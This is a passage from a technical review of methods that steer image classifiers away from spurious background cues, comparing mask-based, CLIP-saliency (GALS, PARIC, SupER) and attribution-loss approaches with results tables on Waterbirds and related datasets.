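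*Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (Islam and Miller, 2026) tested how wording affects SAM 3 by giving it five phrasings for each class in 13 image collections. On microscope images of cell nuclei, "nucleus" scored 0.003 out of 1 and "bright spots" scored 0.742. Only a comparison with labeled outlines showed which phrase worked. Wording mattered less on everyday photographs, but a randomly chosen phrasing still scored only 62 to 75% as high as the best one.

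A segmentation model may be unable to make fine distinctions, however the phrase is worded. When Islam and Miller gave SAM 3 correct outlines and asked only for the class, it distinguished ten animal species almost perfectly but did barely better than chance on eight similar-looking cell lines. This is a reason to use a general phrase such as "bird". The mask only has to locate the bird, and the classifier can learn the difference between a gull and a sparrow from its labels.

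**Small objects.** The 7-by-7 grid is a problem for small objects, but finer resolution alone does not solve it. On one set of densely packed cells, SAM 2's automatic mode, which tries a regular grid of points across the image, found 16.7% of the cells. Given a correct box for each cell, the same model outlined 88.0% of them acceptably, so most of the loss came from not finding the cells. Similarly, a pipeline like Grounded SAM can fail on small objects because of its detector, even if its outlines are good.

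**Spill onto the background.** The most worrying failure for this purpose is a map that highlights the spurious cue. CLIP learned from captioned photographs, and those captioned "duck" often show water. Water features can therefore raise an image's similarity to the word "duck", and Grad-CAM will correctly show that contribution by highlighting the lake. Training with such a map would allow the classifier to use water as a shortcut.

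The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. When Petryk and colleagues used CLIP to classify Waterbirds images without further training, its accuracy was 73.2% averaged over the four groups and 43.5% in the worst group. These results are consistent with CLIP associating types of bird with backgrounds, although they also note that "landbird" and "waterbird" are rare terms that CLIP may not know well. "Bird" should be a safer prompt than either, because birds appear in captions with all kinds of scenery. Petryk and colleagues also show some Waterbirds and food images on which CLIP's map misses the object. On these images, the trained classifier's saliency map also fails to avoid the distractors. A more direct test would be to paste the same bird onto water and land and check whether the highlighted background changes.

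Segmenters' masks should spill less into the background, because their training data include object outlines. Context may still affect whether they produce a mask at all. Carion and colleagues write that cues from the entire image are important for recognizing whether an object is present, so they separated that decision from locating the object. A segmenter could therefore outline most ducks on water accurately but miss more of the ducks in forests, which are the training examples that contradict the shortcut of using water to recognize ducks.

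### Learned masks and the ALIGN study

One response to bad masks is to learn them together with the classifier. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, call their version ALIGN. A small network, the masker, produces a graded mask M for each image. Let f be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and let ⊙ stand for multiplying pixel by pixel. The masker tries to make

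d = f(x ⊙ M) − f(x ⊙ (1 − M))

as close to 1 as possible, which means that the classifier should be confident when it sees only the marked region and not when it sees only the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier trains alone for 200 iterations. After that, the two networks take turns, and the classifier's loss includes a term that pulls its Grad-CAM map toward the current mask.

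Hong and colleagues compared this with three alternatives: masks from SAM, each pixel's brightness used as a mask, and no masks. The table gives test accuracy on four photo collections that share five classes.

| Masks used in training | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
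| Learned | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

The paper's text describes SAM masks as an improvement over no masks, but accuracy was lower with them than without on all four collections. Brightness masks, which have no particular connection to the object, gave higher accuracy than SAM masks on all four. Learned masks had the highest accuracy on three collections, beating the next best method by at most 0.8 points, and were slightly behind on the fourth. The comparison with no masks needs caution because the no-mask results match those for a competing method, DRE, to the last digit, and so may not come from a separate run.

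These results are evidence against poor masks more than against segmenters in general. Hong and colleagues used SAM without specifying what to segment, and they describe many of its masks as irrelevant, fragmented or nearly empty. Grounded SAM or SAM 3 might do much better with the class name as a prompt. The study also doesn't settle whether graded masks are better than hard ones, because the learned masks were both graded and fitted to the task, while SAM's were neither.

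A test on trained classifiers supports the same conclusion. The researchers blurred everything outside the mask and measured accuracy again. An ordinary classifier scored 85.4% on the original VOC2007 images, 85.9% with learned masks and 80.0% with SAM masks, so blurring outside SAM's masks evidently removed information the classifier needed.

A more basic limitation is that the learned masks are not based on any instruction. The masker selects whatever region makes the classifier confident. On Waterbirds-100%, a classifier that relies on water would be confident when shown only the lake and unsure when shown only the bird. A mask over the lake would then satisfy the objective, and the next round of training would reinforce the shortcut. In 12 transfer tests, which trained the classifier on one of the four collections and tested it on another, ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8. Those tests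 did not include the SAM variant, and ALIGN trailed DRE by 17 points in one of them.

### Instructions that no region mask can express

Even a perfect mask only specifies where the evidence may come from. If R is the set of allowed pixels, the classifier may use any function of the values in R. A mask therefore cannot express an instruction that distinguishes between two functions of the same pixels.

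A region mask cannot express "use the bird's shape, not its color," because the pixels that show the shape also show the color. They show the texture too. Adding an adjective to the prompt does not help. SAM 3 uses "striped" in "striped cat" to select the right cat, but its mask covers the whole animal, so the classifier can still use the cat's size or ears. In Petryk and colleagues' example of an age classifier confounded by race, wrinkles and skin color are both in the face, so a mask that removed one would remove much of the other.

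Position is a less obvious case, because a mask itself specifies positions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate stars from moons, and it used the location of the shape. A mask drawn around each star would allow exactly the pixels that show the star, but the network could still infer the location from those pixels.

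## A task description as the constraint

Petryk and colleagues' method, GALS (Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification), combines a task phrase, CLIP's saliency maps and a gradient penalty. The user names the task ("a photo of a bird") rather than the misleading cue.

### The GALS loss

For a batch of m training images, GALS minimizes

L = (1/m) Σᵢ [ −log pᵢ + λ Σⱼ (1 − Gᵢⱼ) · |∂sᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ| ].

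Here pᵢ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class of image i, sᵢ is the classifier's output, xᵢⱼ is one pixel value and Gᵢⱼ is the guidance map at that pixel. The first term is the cross-entropy and the second is the explanation penalty.

Ross and colleagues squared each gradient, whereas GALS takes its absolute value. This matters for backgrounds because they cover many pixels. If the gradients outside the bird add up to 1 and all fall on one pixel, both penalties are 1. If they are spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, the absolute penalty is still 1, but the squared penalty is only 0.0001. Petryk and colleagues tried both on Waterbirds-95% and chose absolute values, with λ = 10,000.

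The trained classifier runs without CLIP because the map is used only to compute the penalty during training. The classifier never receives the map as an input or multiplies its features by it. At test time it is an ordinary ResNet-50, which takes little compute to run, but the background is not masked. The penalty can therefore help only by changing the network's weights.

### Results on Waterbirds

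| Accuracy, % | Average, 95% | Worst group, 95% | Average, 100% | Worst group, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 73.2 | 43.5 | 75.7 | 46.7 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 80.6 | 56.9 | 68.4 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 86.9 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 34.3 |
| GALS | 89.1 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 56.7 |

On Waterbirds-95%, GALS beat the best baseline by 2.9 points in the worst group, only slightly more than the standard deviation across ten runs. On Waterbirds-100%, it beat ABN by 15 points and ordinary training by 22. A larger gain is plausible there because the training images contain no exceptions to the background rule, so the phrase supplies information that the labels lack. GALS still misclassified 43% of the worst group, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

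Training a linear classifier on CLIP's features lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% from 46.7% to 32.2%, presumably because the classifier learned from the biased labels to use the background information in those features. GALS, which combines CLIP with the ordinary network, did better than either alone.

GALS needs no background labels. However, Petryk and colleagues chose its settings by measuring accuracy on validation images that show each type of bird equally often on land and water, and a developer may not have such images.

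GALS also raised the Pointing Game score, from 60.0% to 69.4% on Waterbirds-95% and from 46.5% to 59.3% on Waterbirds-100%. Petryk and colleagues computed these scores with RISE, which makes them more informative than input gradients, because the penalty acts directly on the gradients. The peak of the RISE map still missed the bird in about four out of ten images on Waterbirds-100%.

### Switching the task by changing the words

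For the background version of Waterbirds-100%, which has the same training set as the bird version, Petryk and colleagues changed the prompts to "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", each preceded by "a photo of" or "an image of". They combined the six maps by taking the largest value at each pixel.

| Task | Prompts | Average, ordinary | Average, GALS | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, GALS |
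|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Birds | 69.8 | 79.7 | 34.3 | 56.7 |
| Backgrounds | Scenery | 86.8 | 89.0 | 72.9 | 80.2 |

The background task was easier from the start, but the scenery prompts still raised its worst-group accuracy by 7.32 points. A gradient penalty might help regardless of which region the map highlights, perhaps by making the network smoother, and the two worst-group gains don't rule this out. A general shift toward predicting the rarer class would help with waterbirds on land in the bird task and with landbirds on water in the background task.

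The averages are better evidence. The bird and background conflict in half of the test images, and with only two classes, any answer to such an image is right for one task and wrong for the other. A single network's averages on the two tasks can therefore add up to at most 150%. The network trained with bird prompts averaged 79.7% on birds, so it could have averaged at most 70.3% on backgrounds. The network trained with scenery prompts averaged 89.0% on backgrounds, at least 18.7 points higher, although both networks were trained on the same images and labels.

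The wording of the prompts probably does not explain all of that difference. By the same calculation, the two ordinary networks, which had no prompts, differ by at least 6.6 points, possibly because the researchers used the validation labels to decide which stage of training to keep. The researchers also used a smaller λ for the scenery prompts, 1,000 instead of 10,000. But the GALS networks had the same validation labels as the ordinary ones, and their gap between the tasks was about 12 points larger. It is not obvious why a penalty that ignored the content of the prompts would push the network toward birds in one experiment and toward scenery in the other.

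### Red meat and apparent gender

The other two experiments by Petryk and colleagues used data in which nobody had planted the bias. The first used five kinds of red meat from Food-101, a collection of food photographs whose creators deliberately left errors in the training labels. Some foods also appear together more often than others, such as sauce with baby back ribs. With the prompts "an image of meat" and "a photo of meat", GALS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for ordinary training and 69.4% for ABN. The gain is much larger than the variation between runs, but the dataset has no labels for sauce or other side dishes, so the result doesn't show which cue the network stopped using.

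The second experiment classified people in MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, as "man", "woman" or the neutral "person". The labels came from the words in the captions, so they describe apparent gender. The training set had 10,565 men and 4,802 women, and the test set had 500 of each. The prompts named only "a person".

| Method | Men: correct | Men: labeled women | Women: correct | Women: labeled men | Outcome divergence |
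|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.6 | 6.2 | 66.8 | 28.6 | 0.071 |
| Extra weight on rarer classes | 80.2 | 11.2 | 68.0 | 28.6 | 0.040 |
| ABN | 84.8 | 4.6 | 68.8 | 25.4 | 0.068 |
| GALS | 79.8 | 11.8 | 74.2 | 22.6 | 0.022 |

Outcome divergence compares how often the classifier gives men and women the correct, opposite and neutral labels. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions, which is 0 if they are identical. GALS had the lowest value. It also labeled 512 people as men and 430 as women, much closer to equal than the 561 and 365 under ordinary training.

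However, while GALS mislabeled fewer women as men, it mislabeled more men as women, so the share of people given the opposite gender barely changed (17.4% to 17.2%). ABN had the lowest share, 15.0%. Giving the rarer classes more weight also lowered the divergence, without any guidance about regions. GALS did improve the chosen fairness measure, but this is weak evidence that the classifier relies less on people's surroundings. GALS and ABN also had nearly the same Pointing Game score (62.6% and 62.7%), while ordinary training scored 57.8%.

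### Other attention mechanisms and guides

Petryk and colleagues also tried penalizing ABN's attention weights or the classifier's Grad-CAM map instead of its input gradients. They combined each option with maps from two versions of CLIP, one built on a ResNet-50 and one on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the validation results.

| Penalized quantity | CLIP version | Waterbirds-95%, class average | Waterbirds-95%, waterbirds | Women classified correctly |
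|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABN attention | Transformer | 86.9 | 83.1 | 68.4 |
| ABN attention | ResNet-50 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 60.4 |
| Grad-CAM | Transformer | 87.2 | 83.1 | 70.2 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 66.2 |
| Input gradients | Transformer | 88.3 | 84.2 | 68.6 |
| Input gradients | ResNet-50 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 72.2 |

Input gradients gave the best class average on Waterbirds with either version of CLIP. The researchers chose the ResNet-50 version for GALS because it did best on the minority classes, although the transformer version had a higher class average with all three penalties. For ABN and Grad-CAM, penalizing evidence outside the region worked slightly better than making the classifier's map match CLIP's.

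The guide can be trained on far fewer captioned images than CLIP's 400 million. In a three-run test on Waterbirds-100%, worst-group accuracy was 55.3% with CLIP as the guide, 53.0% with a similar model trained on 15 million images, and 51.2% with one trained on 3 million. It makes sense that less data would be enough if the guide only has to locate a bird.

### Averaging many maps

In *PARIC*, Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) argue that a single CLIP map doesn't account for ambiguity, since one caption can describe many pictures and one picture can fit many captions. They extend CLIP with small trained networks that replace each image or text vector with a probability distribution. For each image and phrase, they draw 50 pairs of vectors, compute a Grad-CAM map for each pair, and take the mean or median at every pixel. The rest of the method, including the penalty, is the same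 as in GALS.

| Overall accuracy, % | GALS | PARIC, mean | PARIC, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95% | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Waterbirds-100% | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| Apparent gender | 68.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Red meat | 73.3 | 73.5 | 73.4 |

All the gains are smaller than the standard deviation of GALS across five runs. PARIC's results often varied less between runs, but on red meat, for example, the median version had twice the standard deviation of GALS. Averaging also cannot correct an error that all 50 maps share, such as a tendency to highlight water for "bird".

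The Waterbirds figures are hard to interpret because Nautiyal and colleagues report 96.7% for GALS on Waterbirds-100%, whereas Petryk and colleagues reported 79.7%. Different ways of averaging the groups are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The test images may have shared the bias of the training images, in which case a classifier that used only the background would also score highly. Nautiyal and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, so their results do not show whether PARIC reduces reliance on the background.

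### Superclass names

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) resolves the same label ambiguity as in the task-switching experiment by naming the superclass, a category one level above the classes, such as "bird" for landbirds and waterbirds. Its method, SupER, gives background features a separate part of the representation instead of only penalizing them.

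SupER's encoder compresses each image into two blocks of 256 numbers, one meant for the bird and one for everything else. A decoder has to reconstruct the image from both, and a further term encourages the numbers to vary independently. Each block has its own classifier. If G is CLIP's map for "a bird", and M₁ and M₂ are gradient-based saliency maps for the two classifiers, training adds the penalty

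‖G − M₁‖² + ‖(1 − G) − M₂‖².

The first classifier should therefore depend on the bird and the second on the rest of the image. Only the first makes predictions at test time. Unlike the penalty in GALS, this one also applies when a classifier depends too little on its assigned region.

Liu and colleagues use a linear regression model to justify dropping the second block. In the model, two features have correlation ρ in training and are uncorrelated at test time. If only the first feature determines the label, using both increases the expected extra test error, by a factor of 2/(1 − ρ²) when all variances are equal. This factor is about 20 for ρ = 0.95. If both features belong to the bird and nobody knows which one matters, using both is safer, because choosing the wrong one causes an error that more data cannot remove, while the extra error from using both shrinks as the dataset grows. SupER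 therefore also penalizes large weights in the first classifier, to make it rely on many bird features.

| Worst-group accuracy, % | Waterbirds-95% | Waterbirds-100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| GALS | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 | 56.5 |
| SupER | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary training, backgrounds removed | 85.6 | 83.0 |

The last row describes a network trained and tested on birds without backgrounds. On Waterbirds-100%, SupER came within about 3 points of that network, while GALS closed less than a quarter of the gap between it and ordinary training. Group DRO can't give more weight to combinations of bird and background that never occur in training, but it did better than SupER on Waterbirds-95%, where every combination occurs.

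GALS did not reliably help on other datasets in the same study. In the hardest version of MetaShift, the training images show dogs with boats or surfboards and cats with sofas or beds, while the test images show both animals with shelves. Worst-group accuracy was 52.6% for ordinary training, 50.0% for GALS and 71.4% for SupER. On six versions of Spawrious, which pairs dog breeds with different scenery, the averages for the same three methods were 64.9%, 66.0% and 82.9%.

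These results come with a condition similar to the one for GALS. Liu and colleagues stopped training SupER when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, and measuring that accuracy requires images of every group and labels for their backgrounds. They say they chose this stopping rule for fair comparison and that the method does not require it.

Changing the prompt had a large effect in one case and almost none in others:

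| Prompt in place of "a bird" | Change, Waterbirds-95% | Change, Waterbirds-100% |
|---|---|---|
| "an animal" | −29.2 | −44.8 |
| "a waterfowl" | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| "a songbird" | −2.8 | −1.2 |

"Waterfowl" is the wrong word for most of the training images, but Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's maps for it look much like those for "bird". The words affect training only through the map, so a wrong word does little harm if CLIP still highlights the bird. "Animal" is correct but probably gives a less precise map. Using it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% to roughly 35%, below the result of ordinary training. Removing the penalty on large weights reduced accuracy there by only 0.1 points.

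This makes it risky to leave the choice of phrase to a language model. When Liu and colleagues asked one for the shared superclass, it returned "bird" for Waterbirds but "animal" for the cats and dogs in MetaShift. In their tests, "animal" did worse than "a cat or a dog" on all four versions of MetaShift, by up to 8.3 points.

### Language guidance without regions

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, use language without specifying where the evidence should come from. Their explicit method gives a description of each class to a frozen language model, which turns it into a vector. For a batch of N images, training adds

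(1/N²) ‖Sᵥ − Sₗ‖².

Each entry of Sᵥ is the cosine similarity between the vision network's features for two images, and the matching entry of Sₗ is the similarity between the descriptions of their classes. Images whose classes have similar descriptions should therefore have similar features.

With only two classes, the penalty uses very little of the text, because the language model contributes a single number, the similarity between the two class descriptions. That number is the target similarity for two images of different classes, and the target for two images of the same class is 1. On Waterbirds-100%, a network that recognized only water could achieve as low a penalty as one that recognized birds.

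The implicit method uses no text. It inserts a frozen, pretrained language model between the vision network and the classifier. Trainable layers convert the features into the language model's format and back. This block stays in place after training, unlike CLIP in GALS.

| Accuracy, % | Ordinary | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall | 62.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
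| Skewed CelebA, overall | 61.3 | 72.1 | 75.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 58.7 | 65.6 | 60.0 |

Both methods helped on skewed CelebA, a gender classification task in which hair color is the spurious cue. On Waterbirds, however, they still misclassified about 80% of waterbirds on land. The ordinary network classified 12.5% of that group correctly, far below the baselines in other Waterbirds studies. The explicit method gained 6.9 points on TinyImageNet, a general image dataset with many classes, where the similarities between descriptions contain much more information than they do for two classes.

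Much of the explicit method's improvement on Skewed CelebA does not depend on what the descriptions mean, although Gowda and colleagues attribute the method's gains to that meaning. Assigning the descriptions to the wrong classes still gave 68.9%, which preserved about 70% of the original gain. If the two descriptions were only swapped, the similarity between them, and therefore the penalty, would not change. A language model with random weights also reached 67.3%.

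## Choosing the attribution method, the layer and the loss

GALS penalizes input gradients at the pixels. A developer could instead use another attribution method, apply it at a deeper layer, or use a different loss to compare the result with the guidance map. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) varied all three under one protocol in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. Their guidance maps were bounding boxes, which take less work to draw than outlines but usually include some background. Most of the experiments used PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs in which one image can have several labels.

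### The attribution methods

Input × Gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient of the score S with respect to that value, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. Most image networks are piecewise linear, and within each piece this product is the value's contribution to the score. The method gives saturated features zero attribution because their gradient is zero.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference image x′, often a black one, to the actual image x:

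IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where gᵢ is the input gradient at the given point. The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′). In the earlier example, the score was the smaller of 1 and w, and the picture had w = 3, so its input gradient was zero. On the path from w = 0 to w = 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 after that. The attribution is therefore 3 · 1/3 = 1, which is the whole score. Approximating the integral takes many gradient computations, so Rao and colleagues used X-DNN, a modified ResNet-50 that gives the exact value in a single backward pass.

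They also tested Grad-CAM and got similar results. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is almost the same as Input × Gradient applied to the last layer's features, except that it removes negative values.

B-cos explanations require a special network. An ordinary unit computes w · x, the product of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit has weights of length 1 and multiplies this product by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1), with B greater than 1, so it responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For any one image, the whole network then acts as a single linear function whose weights depend on the image:

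Sₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢ(x) · xᵢ.

The explanation for class k is the map of the terms Wₖᵢ(x) · xᵢ. These terms add up to the class score, so the map accounts exactly for that one output. It doesn't show what the network would do with another background, because a new background also changes W(x). The existing software treated W(x) as a constant when computing gradients, so Rao and colleagues had to rewrite it before they could train on these maps.

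### Four losses on a small map

Let aⱼ be the attribution at pixel j for one class, and let Gⱼ be 1 inside the boxes for that class and 0 outside. Write a⁺ⱼ for the attribution with negative values set to zero, âⱼ for aⱼ divided by the largest absolute value in the map, and â⁺ⱼ for a⁺ⱼ divided by the largest positive value. For a map of n pixels, the four losses are

Energy = −Σⱼ Gⱼ a⁺ⱼ / Σⱼ a⁺ⱼ,

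L1 = (1/n) Σⱼ |Gⱼ − â⁺ⱼ|,

per-pixel cross-entropy = −(1/Σⱼ Gⱼ) Σⱼ Gⱼ log â⁺ⱼ,

Ross-style = Σⱼ (1 − Gⱼ) âⱼ².

The Energy loss is minus the share of positive evidence that falls inside the box. The Ross-style loss adapts the penalty from Ross and colleagues to any attribution method and, unlike the original, normalizes the attributions.

Suppose the map has 2 by 2 cells and the bird fills the top left one. Map P has a value of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Map Q is the same except that it has 0.5 in the top right cell, which shows water. A tight box contains only the bird's cell, and a loose box contains the whole top row.

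| Loss | P, tight box | Q, tight box | P, loose box | Q, loose box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −1 | −0.67 | −1 | −1 |
| L1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.35 |
| Ross-style | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With the tight box, Energy, L1 and the Ross-style loss all favor P. Cross-entropy is the same for both maps because it excludes everything outside the box, so it does not directly penalize the shortcut. With the loose box, L1 favors Q, the map with evidence on the water, and would reach zero only if both cells in the box had a value of 1. Energy is −1 for both maps because it depends on the share of evidence inside the box, not how it is spread there.

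A network can therefore lower the Energy loss by reducing the evidence outside the box or by increasing the evidence inside it. The loss ignores negative attributions, so background that counts against a class adds nothing to it.

### Localization and accuracy

Rao and colleagues measured localization by the share of positive evidence inside the box, which is the Energy loss without its minus sign. They also used intersection over union (IoU), which turns the map into a binary region and divides the area it shares with the box by the total area the two cover. They measured classification with F1, which combines precision and recall. They ran each configuration with three penalty weights and compared all checkpoints that offered the best available trade-offs among the three measures.

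The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and the share of evidence in the box, on both datasets and at both the first and last layers. L1 gave the best IoU with few exceptions. Both results are expected because Energy directly optimizes the share of evidence in the box and L1 rewards filling the box. A better test used the object outlines available for some VOC images. Of the evidence inside the box, Energy placed a larger share on the object itself than L1 did.

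At the input layer, B-cos networks had the best-localized maps. One B-cos network trained with the Energy loss had 71.7% of its evidence in the box and an F1 of 79.4%. The best shares for the other networks were 62.3% for X-DNN (F1 68.9%) and 55.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 (F1 69.0%). These shares come from different attribution methods on different networks, so they don't show that the B-cos network relied less on the background.

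Improving localization usually reduced accuracy. This makes sense on VOC and COCO, because the test photographs have the same typical surroundings as the training photographs, so context remains useful. Some models improved on both, such as an X-DNN that gained 7.2 points in the share of evidence and 1.4 points in F1.

Guidance at the last layer improved localization for all three types of network. Guidance at the input layer barely improved IoU except for B-cos networks, perhaps because the other networks' maps are too noisy to optimize well. Guidance at a deeper layer can also improve the maps at the pixels. With a B-cos network, guidance at a middle layer gave similar localization at the pixels and made training 1.7 times as fast. But deep features can mix the bird with the water next to it, which is also a problem with class activation maps.

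The method needs few boxes. With boxes for only 25 VOC images, 1% of the training data, the share of evidence inside the box rose by up to 23.0 points and F1 fell by 0.3 points. The improvement in IoU was only 1.4 points and came with a 2.5-point drop in F1. Boxes for 10% of the images worked nearly as well as boxes for all of them. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports that its variant of the gradient penalty needed annotations for only 20% of examples. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, the Energy results hardly changed but the L1 results became markedly worse, as the example with the loose box would suggest.

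### Results on Waterbirds

For Waterbirds-100%, Rao and colleagues used bounding boxes for 1% of the training images (about 48). They also removed landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from the validation set, so that checkpoint selection could not favor the intended task. The GALS experiments did not have this safeguard.

| Accuracy, % | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
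| B-cos, no guidance | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, Energy at input | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| B-cos, L1 at input | 37.0 | 51.1 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary, no guidance | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary, Energy at input | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary, Energy at last layer | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary, L1 at last layer | 57.1 | 55.4 | 77.8 |

The paper's main results treat waterbirds on land as the worst group, and the B-cos network gained 12.7 points on that group with the Energy loss. But the network was less accurate on landbirds on water, so its worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only from 37.2% to 40.4% with Energy, and it did not improve with L1.

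The largest gains came from guiding an ordinary ResNet-50 at its last layer, even though B-cos networks had better maps on VOC. The ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy of 56.1% is close to the 56.7% that Petryk and colleagues reported for GALS, but the setups differ, and the accuracy for landbirds on water had a standard deviation of 7 points between runs.

Rao and colleagues also ran the background task, in which they allowed attribution only outside the box. Without guidance, the B-cos network gave the answer that matched the bird for 43.4% of waterbirds on land. This rose to 56.1% when the Energy loss favored the bird and fell to 37.2% when it favored the background. The boxes therefore influenced which rule the network learned, but neither guided network followed the intended rule consistently. In the ordinary network, guidance at the input lowered overall accuracy on the background task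 from 78.1% to 75.1%.

### Raw or normalized attributions

GALS and the original penalty from Ross and colleagues use raw gradients. If a network halves its gradient at every pixel, the absolute penalty falls by half and the squared penalty by three quarters, even though the lake matters as much as before relative to the bird. The classification loss limits this, but the network can still lower a raw penalty by becoming less sensitive to the whole image. Dividing the gradient map by its maximum or total prevents this, because scaling the whole map then leaves the penalty unchanged.

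Normalized losses have a different loophole. Suppose the bird and the lake each contribute 1 to the score, so half of the evidence is in the box. If the bird's contribution grows to 9, the share in the box rises to 90%, even though the lake's contribution hasn't changed. The network may then classify the bird correctly on an unfamiliar background, since the bird outweighs the lake. But the score still changes with the background, so the network is not invariant to it.

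Dembinsky and colleagues tested a penalty on the share of absolute input gradients outside the object. Apart from the use of absolute values, this is the Energy loss plus 1, so their finding that attribution maps improve much more than accuracy applies to Energy-style losses more widely. The maps improved most clearly for gradient-based explanations, which resemble the penalized quantity, and less for methods such as LIME that perturb the image. Using the same masks to train on pictures of the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, three times the best average gain from constraining attributions.

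### Choosing the penalty weight

The right weight depends on the scale of the loss. Energy always lies between −1 and 0, whereas the Ross-style loss sums over all pixels outside the box. Rao and colleagues used weights 100 times larger for Energy. They multiplied the weights by another 100 when only 1% of the images had boxes.

Localization often responds to very small loss weights. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, the smallest nonzero weight already shifted the explanations, and larger ones added little. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), a study of Grad-CAM guidance in medical images, reports the same response to small weights in four architectures. Classification changed little over most of the range, although one vision transformer lost precision at the highest weight. A better map is therefore weak evidence that the weight is large enough to affect decisions.

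Dembinsky and colleagues selected weights by accuracy on test images with randomly assigned cues, so a developer who has no such images can expect somewhat smaller gains than they reported.

### Contextual decomposition and expected gradients

Training on an input gradient requires second derivatives, because the optimizer must differentiate that gradient with respect to the network's parameters. This takes extra time and memory. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). For a chosen group of input values, contextual decomposition splits the output of every layer into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ for everything else. At the last layer, β + γ equals the network's class scores, and β measures the importance of the group. CDEP penalizes the absolute difference between β and a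 target, which is zero for a group that should not matter. The network computes β on the forward pass, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation.

Since β is defined for groups, CDEP can treat single pixels differently from combinations of pixels. Rieger and colleagues used this on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own color in training and the colors are inverted at test time. A single pixel shows color but not shape, so penalizing the importance of randomly sampled single pixels pushes the network to use shape, which no region mask could do.

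Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, kept gradients but made integrated gradients cheap enough for training. Normally that method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image, and the choice of reference image affects the result. With a black reference, for example, black pixels can never receive any attribution. Their method, expected gradients, averages over references drawn from the training data:

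EGᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)),

with α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. One random pair of x′ and α per image is enough at each training step, because the errors average out over many steps. The penalty also acts on points between training images. This makes it harder for a network to hide a dependence by being flat at each training example, as in the earlier example of a network that distinguishes ten shades of gray.

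Erion and colleagues mainly used expected gradients without masks, for example to make neighboring pixels have similar attributions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this made a network more robust to noise but lowered its ordinary test accuracy from 93% to 85%. Rieger and colleagues compared the methods on two versions of MNIST:

| | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Expected gradients | CDEP |
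|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST, accuracy (%) | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| ColorMNIST, accuracy (%) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 31.0 |
| Seconds per epoch, Decoy MNIST | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Peak memory, Decoy MNIST (GB) | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.068 |

All three penalties solved Decoy MNIST, where the spurious cue has its own pixels. Only CDEP beat guessing on ColorMNIST, and it still got more than two thirds of the digits wrong. CDEP was also slower than the gradient penalty in these tests and used the most memory. Rieger and colleagues expect its advantage to appear when developers freeze the early layers and train only the last ones. Erion and colleagues dispute the broader claim about speed, attributing the reported differences to errors in how Rieger and colleagues reimplemented their method, expected gradients. They found that it often trained faster.

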